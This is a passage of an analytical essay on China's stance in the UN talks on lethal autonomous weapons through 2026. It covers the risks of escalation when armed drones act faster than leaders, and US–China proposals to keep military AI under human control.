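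Which explanation is right affects how other governments should negotiate. If the ambiguity is strategic, argument will achieve little. Outside pressure would be needed, and Mako sees no realistic prospect of it. If the ambiguity results from competing practices, foreign governments may be able to strengthen one side, for instance by discussing test standards with Chinese engineers who already want reliable systems.

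China's own explanation is that definitions have to come first. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that China would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states had agreed on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of regulation. In the 2022 paper, China calls the definition the key to any practical control measure and argues that broader discussions will produce more disagreement, because the same technology has civilian and military uses.

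This argument has some merit. A treaty has to specify what an army may not use, and the laser protocol could be short because it banned one recognisable thing. Autonomous weapons are harder to recognise, because a camera, a processor and recognition software could be parts of a crop-spraying drone as easily as of a munition.

But states often settle definitions during negotiations, when they have a reason to compromise. The governments that wrote the Convention on Cluster Munitions finished it in about 15 months, though they argued over what a cluster munition was until the final conference in 2008. But China, Russia and the United States never joined, so the example also supports China's view that major powers won't accept a treaty whose scope they have not agreed to. The definition-first argument has a serious weakness, which is that any state can use the consensus rule to block negotiations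 indefinitely by continuing to dispute the definition.

### Votes and statements since 2025

On 6 November 2025, 156 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that the resolution asked members of the weapons convention to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

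China could have supported most of the resolution. It left the work to the convention, which China considers the right forum, and completing the elements would help settle the description and scope, which China wants done first. China probably objected to the reference to future negotiation. But it only abstained, while the United States and Russia opposed the text.

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted later that month, again calls the convention the most appropriate forum and expresses hope for substantive progress "as soon as possible". It covers the convention as a whole and says more about mine clearance than about AI. It refers to the 2021 position paper but not to the five criteria. Mako reports that China had kept to the criteria in the expert group throughout 2025, so their absence from such a general paper is weak evidence of a change.

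In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of meetings outside the UN. Thirty-five countries supported its non-binding declaration, but China and the United States did not. China had endorsed the statement from the first summit in 2023 but not the one from the second in 2024. Its preference for consensus at the UN may explain why it did not endorse the later two, though a non-binding declaration would not have restricted the PLA much.

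The following month Jiang Bin made the defence ministry's statement on "human primacy" in response to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. TRT World reports that Jiang warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that a dystopia like the one in *The Terminator* could one day come true.

Taken literally, that warning goes much further than the five criteria. It would apply to the jammed swarm, which gives software the power to decide who dies but would not be covered by China's ban. Jiang also objected to AI "excessively" affecting war decisions, which permits some influence, and required human control of "all relevant weapon systems" without explaining which are relevant. The 2021 paper contains the same qualifier. Jiang's statement is good evidence that the ministry wants people to associate China with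 human control and the United States with its absence, but much weaker evidence of a new rule for Chinese weapons.

### The 2026 negotiations

In September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus, so China at least did not block it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the report describes lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, and the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

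The description of the weapons is much broader than China's criteria. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not what it was designed to do. The chair also distinguished between targets that people have chosen and a class of targets from which the system chooses. If an officer identifies a particular enemy formation and sends drones against it, people have chosen the target group. If the officer orders drones to find and destroy radars, the system chooses which radars to attack, so the description can cover that system.

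On that reading, the munition, the swarm and the learning drone would probably all count as lethal autonomous weapons. An abort link would not exempt the munition, because it could still attack without anyone intervening. This does not make any of the three illegal, since the report describes a category and leaves open which weapons in it a treaty should ban. But the report weakens China's argument for waiting, because states now have an agreed working description, one of the two things China said must come before negotiations.

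States that agree on the words may still disagree about what they mean. The negotiators had worked with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American preference for judgement with other states' preference for control. In the same session Turkey declared that references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. China could easily accept that interpretation too.

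In October 2026, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, seven more than the year before (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow the expert group's work. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year, while a Peruvian ambassador proposed finishing one by 2028.

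Neither proposal succeeded. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia rejected both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first and the second had been removed. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but news reports match this account of the outcome and Russia's part in it.

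Løvold does not name China among those who blocked the text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, lists China among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. By the same account, Britain, France, Germany and Japan preferred a non-binding agreement, so China's declared position was closer than theirs to that of the treaty's supporters. The United States said that Xi and President Trump had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week, a subject beyond the two countries' earlier understanding on nuclear weapons.

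China risked little by giving its support, since Russia was certain to object and a protocol based on the five criteria would hardly restrict the PLA, but supporting the proposal was still more than abstaining. The next two years will be a better test of China's position. The conference president, Julien Thöni, expects the group to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. China has proposed the same division since 2022. If it accepts a ban on weapons that nobody can stop, whether or not they are also indiscriminate and able to learn, the ban will cover weapons that armies might want. If China insists that a weapon must meet all five criteria, the ban will not cover the jammed swarm, and its treatment will depend on what human involvement each state considers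 necessary.

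## Escalation when machines act faster than leaders

How much a state leaves to machines also affects whether its leaders can stop a small clash from growing. China's 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, "escalation of conflicts" and damage to global stability.

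Strategists distinguish between intended and accidental escalation. China escalated intentionally in August 2022, when it fired ballistic missiles into the sea around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Accidental escalation starts with something that nobody in charge ordered, such as a malfunction or an operator's mistake. On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese navy crew mistakenly fired a supersonic anti-ship missile in China's direction, killing the captain of a Taiwanese fishing boat. China did not respond with force, but it might if a similar mistake happened when tensions were higher.

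Inadvertent escalation starts when one side deliberately does something that the other finds much more threatening than the first side expected. Zhao Tong and Li Bin, two Chinese arms-control specialists, gave an example in 2019 that Jia and Wang quote. In a crisis, the United States sends underwater drones to threaten China's attack submarines. China can't tell whether the drones are also hunting the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles, so it reacts strongly. The United States mistakes the reaction for a provocation and responds.

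An autonomous weapon can combine an accident with a misjudgement of how the other side will react. A commander may let drones defend themselves without thinking it provocative, and one of them may then mistake a passing aircraft for an attacker. Better testing would make this mistake rarer but would not show how the other side would react to it.

### How machines could widen a conflict

The simplest danger is that a machine makes a mistake. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Bresnick (2024) reports that Chinese experts fear AI systems nobody can fully explain will show "unexpected behavior" and cause accidents. Some add that a malfunction in a system fielded without proper testing could lead to "uncontrolled conflict escalation".

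Speed makes mistakes harder to correct because it removes the pauses in which leaders reconsider. In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers debated for most of a week before he announced a blockade of Cuba, and several who had first wanted air strikes changed their minds. Jia and Wang cite the Chinese scholar Luo Xi, who argued in 2019 that decision-making software would shorten wars and so raise the risk of escalation. The danger is greatest if both sides have automated their responses, since neither side's leaders can then slow the exchange on their own.

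Unmanned forces could also make wars easier to start. China's diplomats argued this in Geneva in April 2018, writing that autonomous weapons would lower the cost of war for the countries using them. According to Jia and Wang, a fighter pilot takes about five years and $3 million to $11 million to train. But an army can copy trained software to as many aircraft as it can build. A government that risks neither pilots nor much money has less reason to hesitate. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen support the argument, because Washington would probably not have sent soldiers on most of those missions. The argument is weaker for a war between nuclear powers, where leaders mainly fear what the enemy might do to their cities.

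Luo also argued that autonomous weapons would increase the advantage of striking first, and that better reconnaissance could weaken an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If both sides believe this, each must worry that the other will attack out of fear of being attacked. Rong and Hu's idea that human approval weakens a deterrent adds to the pressure to strike first, since it encourages states to have weapons ready to fire immediately.

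Finally, a government may not know whether a person or a machine took an action. If a warship points its fire-control radar at a foreign aircraft, the pilot takes it as a threat from the captain, who may have meant nothing by it if software switched the radar on. This concern is clearer in a US–Chinese expert dialogue than in the PLA-linked papers that Bresnick quotes. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, participants warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

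But uncertainty about who acted can also help end a crisis. A government that wants to back down can accept the excuse that a machine malfunctioned, even if it privately doubts the excuse.

### Bresnick's review of Chinese scholars

Bresnick's two 2024 publications give the fullest account of these fears. For the CSET study, Bresnick used keywords to find 130 relevant articles in CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, read them all, then concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Many of the writers thought untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or attack its own side.

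The Lawfare article draws on more than 50 Chinese academic papers, probably much the same set, and covers only escalation. Most of the authors worked for the PLA or the defence industry. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Authors affiliated with the PLA Air Force expected AI to make crises harder to control, and others feared that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation". Almost every paper that discussed escalation reached a similar conclusion.

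The scholars also feared that conventional clashes would escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. Some thought AI could make nuclear command and communications less reliable, and so increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

An attack on those communications could also turn a conventional war nuclear. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, expects China to apply AI to command in three stages: first cyberattacks on an enemy's command and communications, then control of China's own weapons in battles and campaigns, and finally advice on strategic decisions. The first stage could lead to nuclear escalation even though it leaves Chinese weapons under human command. If the network under attack also carries nuclear orders, the enemy's leaders may think that a nuclear strike is coming and that they must use their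 weapons before they lose contact with them.

These fears conflict with the PLA's established theory of crises. Official guidance from 2013 said that measured escalation can serve political aims, and Chinese strategists have been fairly confident that they can control a conventional war, though less confident about a nuclear one. To use escalation this way, a leader must be sure that forces will wait for an order before each further step, and drones that return fire on their own remove that assurance.

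The review shows that some people in the PLA's research community have this concern, but not how many. If the papers in the Lawfare article are mostly those from the CSET study, Bresnick chose them because they discuss problems with military AI, so they are likely to be more pessimistic than the wider literature. The article also doesn't say how many of them deal with escalation. None of them is official guidance, and Bresnick saw no indication that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises. The warnings also have not stopped the institutions that published them from building such systems. The National University of Defense Technology, for example, went on to test the "digital chief of staff".

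### Jia and Wang's case for stability

Jia and Wang reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They define strategic stability as a condition in which neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to attack first, because the other could survive the attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. They argue that AI cannot upset this stability, because it cannot help one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons on the ground or at sea, or shoot them down in flight.

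Drones with conventional warheads cannot break open hardened silos or easily find and destroy every mobile launcher hidden in tunnels deep inside a large country. No navy has enough underwater drones to track every missile submarine. AI can only process what a sensor has picked up, so better software cannot find a target that gives no signal. Shooting missiles down is no easier. A drone would have to be near the launch site to catch a missile as it climbs, and is far too slow to catch it later. AI might help existing defences identify warheads, but would not make interceptors much cheaper or more reliable.

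Jia and Wang conclude that nuclear powers do not need to launch their weapons on warning of an attack, and that AI will therefore not shorten the time leaders have to decide. They also think AI could improve those decisions by helping leaders see past their own misperceptions and the interests of the organisations that advise them.

These arguments rest mostly on geography and physics, and have held up better than the same article's description of AI as a tool that follows explicit rules. China's arsenal has also grown, which makes it harder to destroy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had 290 warheads in 2019, the figure Jia and Wang cite, and about 600 by early 2025. However, the Pentagon has since reported that China is moving towards launching on warning. If that is right, a false alarm matters more than Jia and Wang supposed, because leaders may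 have only minutes to recognise it.

Jia and Wang's claim about conventional war is less convincing. They argue that China and the United States deter each other because each could destroy the bases, aircraft carriers, radars and command centres on which the other's forces depend. AI makes these targets easier to destroy but does little to protect them, so in their view both sides should be more afraid of war. But a side that expects to lose its air bases in the first hour of a war also has a strong reason to strike first. Nuclear deterrence is stable because enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate. Jia and Wang suggest that drone swarms could give conventional forces the same ability, but only as a distant possibility.

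Jia and Wang also define stability only by a government's reasons for attacking first, but accidental and inadvertent escalation can happen without any such reason. They partly concede this when they name two remaining risks: a country losing its conventional strength might gamble on its nuclear advantage, and nuclear and conventional forces have become entangled. The underwater drones that Zhao and Li discuss are an example of the second risk, since China could fear that they threaten its nuclear submarines even if they do not.

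Jia and Wang give good reasons to doubt that AI will tempt a great power to launch a surprise nuclear attack. They say much less about a conventional fight that spreads before anyone decides it should.

### Five hundred contacts

Even a very accurate system can make such a fight likely if it makes enough decisions. Suppose that during one day of a crisis, air-defence software assesses 500 contacts (aircraft, drones or ships) that are not attacking, and wrongly chooses to attack one in every 1,000. Officers check each attack before it goes ahead and catch a share *c* of the errors. The chance of at least one wrong attack that day is then:

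P = 1 − (1 − 0.001 × (1 − c))⁵⁰⁰

| Errors that officers catch | Wrong attacks expected per day | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | About 5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | About 22% |
| None | 0.5 | About 39% |

Checks that catch 90 per cent of errors therefore make a wrong attack about eight times less likely over one day, but a crisis can last much longer. After ten days with these checks, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 39 per cent, the same as after one day without them.

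The formula assumes that the errors are independent. They may not be, as with the 20 drones over the parked bus, because one unfamiliar jamming signal could cause the same error many times. Suppose the software still averages half an error a day, but the errors always come in batches of ten. Without any checks, the chance of a bad day falls from 39 per cent to about five, but a bad day now means ten wrong attacks. A government may accept that the loss of one aircraft was a mistake, but if it loses ten, it will probably think it is at war.

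The officers' checks may not be independent of the software either. Suppose half the software's errors are obvious to a person, and the other half come from jamming that also distorts the officers' display. An exercise without jamming would produce only the obvious errors, so the officers would catch them all, but in a crisis with jamming they would catch only half. The PLA could easily believe it was in a better row of the table than the first when it would actually be in the second.

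Making the software safe enough to need no checks would also be difficult. The daily risk would stay below one per cent only if the software wrongly attacked no more than about one contact in 50,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would have to test it on about 150,000 realistic contacts without a wrong attack. Simulations can supply that many contacts, but they may not be realistic. Bresnick found that Chinese experts were already worried about the PLA's standards for testing and evaluation.

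None of these figures describes a real system, and the table doesn't show that people would do better alone. If a crew without software wrongly attacked one contact in 2,000, its daily risk would be 22 per cent, more than four times that of the software with good human checks.

### A collision in the Taiwan Strait

One mistaken attack does not have to lead to a war. Under the three-level scheme of Yuan Yun and colleagues, people would still decide about war and peace even if machines fought the first battle. Whether that is enough to prevent a war depends on what the machines can do before leaders hear about the fighting.

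Suppose China and the United States each have 12 armed drones over the Taiwan Strait, and both let them return fire without approval. At night an American drone collides with a Chinese one in cloud, and only the Chinese drone crashes. The Chinese group's software classifies the loss as an attack, and five seconds later another Chinese drone shoots down an American one. The American group shoots back. If the groups keep taking turns, and each shot takes five seconds and destroys one drone, the last Chinese drone falls 110 seconds after the collision, when one American drone is left. The first report might take half an hour to reach Xi and the American president.

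In this version, human control of strategic decisions works quite well. The fighting has stopped because one side has run out of drones. Nobody has died, and both leaders have time to find out what happened. They could truthfully call it an accident.

Suppose the drones' rules also let them attack whatever launched the opposing drones. After a minute, an American drone hits the coastguard ship that controls the Chinese drones and kills ten of its crew. Xi learns of the collision, the battle and the deaths in a single report, without knowing whether anyone in Washington ordered the strike. Officers warn that more American drones may be on the way and that Chinese bases are vulnerable. Xi still makes the strategic decision, but backing down is much harder than it would have been two minutes after the collision.

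Keeping people in charge of strategy therefore contains this kind of escalation only if rules limit what the machines can do before leaders can respond. The most useful rule would forbid drones to fire at anything with people aboard unless an officer approves. An army could also make its drones break off after one exchange of fire and wait for orders. In the example, that would end the fight after ten seconds, with two Chinese drones and one American drone lost. But an enemy planning a real attack would know that the defenders would stop after one exchange, so a state might accept this rule in peacetime and drop it when war seemed near, which is also when an accident is most dangerous.

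There are good reasons to think drones could make crises safer. A pilot who believes a missile is coming has to act at once to survive, whereas an army can program a drone to go closer, send back pictures and risk being shot down. Software can also compare a contact with flight plans and radar records faster than a tired crew, and might have prevented the *Vincennes* disaster.

Losing a drone is usually less provocative than losing a crew. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

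But the same incident shows why drones may attract more attacks. An Iranian commander said Iran could also have shot down a crewed American plane flying nearby, and had chosen not to. If drones make clashes five times as frequent but each is only a tenth as likely to lead to war, the overall risk of war halves. If they make clashes ten times as frequent and each is a fifth as likely to lead to war, the risk doubles. Major powers' drones have clashed too rarely for anyone to know which case is closer to the truth.

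### The nuclear statement of November 2024

China and the United States have made one specific commitment about machines and escalation. When Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

China probably gave up little by saying this. Stokes had told a US congressional commission that February that Beijing would hesitate to use AI for strategic decisions, because the technology was immature and Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, especially of nuclear weapons. It was still useful for both governments to say it, because each might otherwise have suspected the other of building an automatic nuclear response.

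The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it doesn't restrict AI that detects an attack, estimates its size or recommends a response. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a country could give a job like his to software, send the warning straight to its leader and still comply with the statement.

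It also leaves out attacks on nuclear command systems and all conventional weapons, so it would not apply to the drones over the Taiwan Strait. It sets no standard for how much a leader must understand or how much time the leader must have to decide, and it provides no way to check compliance. Outsiders who can count missiles in satellite images still can't see whether a person or a program approves a launch.

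The principle has outlasted Biden's presidency, though the two governments have added little precise detail to it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that it was an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 statement. The new wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it no longer specifies a decision that a person must make.

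After the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific claim. He said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military operations. Bessent's statement is therefore good evidence of what Washington thinks it agreed to, but weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment.

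Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, even on Bessent's account, neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The drone battle would probably not count as a "major military operation", although it could cause one. A person could also be "involved" in an operation by switching on the system that carries it out.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeats China's objection that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Limits on AI in nuclear command might avoid that objection because they don't depend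 on how many warheads each country has.

### Proposals for further steps

*Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, September 2026) includes proposals from two scholars in the US–Chinese dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson proposes that only people have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes banning AI from deciding on nuclear use by itself and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. Jiang also wants to protect energy, finance and healthcare networks.

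These red lines would fill one of the largest gaps in the 2024 statement. They deal with the kind of cyberattack that could make a conventional war look like the start of a nuclear one, and neither side would have to give up its weapons. Compliance would be hard to verify because the victim of a cyberattack can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose the target. A simpler rule would forbid any attack on nuclear command systems, whether a person or a program starts it. That rule would be easier to apply but harder to agree on, because armies may want to strike command networks that also serve conventional forces.

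Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The difference between China's five criteria and the Pentagon's directive shows why this is necessary. A general definition could take years, but the two governments might agree sooner on particular cases, such as whether a drone may fire at a crewed ship without approval.

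At Tsinghua University in Beijing, Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that China and the United States should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe. A moratorium would do more than the other proposals to slow the competition between the two countries, but each would have to trust the other not to cross the thresholds in secret.

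As a first step, the United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump then announced "joint guardrails", but gave no details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

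Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. They involve no enforcement, verification or limits on what either side builds. This aim is modest but realistic for governments that do not trust each other enough for arms control.

A crisis hotline between China and the United States helps only if both sides answer it. Beijing cut off military communications after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and did not take the American defence secretary's calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the military hotline but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They are now preparing a memorandum on crisis communication, which their defence officials met in Washington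 in early November 2026 to discuss. If China uses silence to apply pressure, a new telephone line will not change that. An AI incident might be an exception, because a government whose own drones have malfunctioned has a strong reason to explain itself.

Jiang proposes a military hotline specifically for AI incidents and warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A call can't interrupt a battle that lasts 110 seconds, so the hotline would be useful mainly afterwards, when leaders are deciding how to respond. A government that had attacked on purpose could claim that its drones had malfunctioned, so the other side would want proof, such as the immediate withdrawal of every drone running the same software.

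Rules agreed in advance would be more useful during the battle. The two navies already have rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and they reviewed them in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They could add a minimum distance between drones, a radio signal that identifies a drone as unmanned, and a requirement to break off after a collision. Each side could tell from its own radar and radio records whether the other was following these rules, without inspecting any software.
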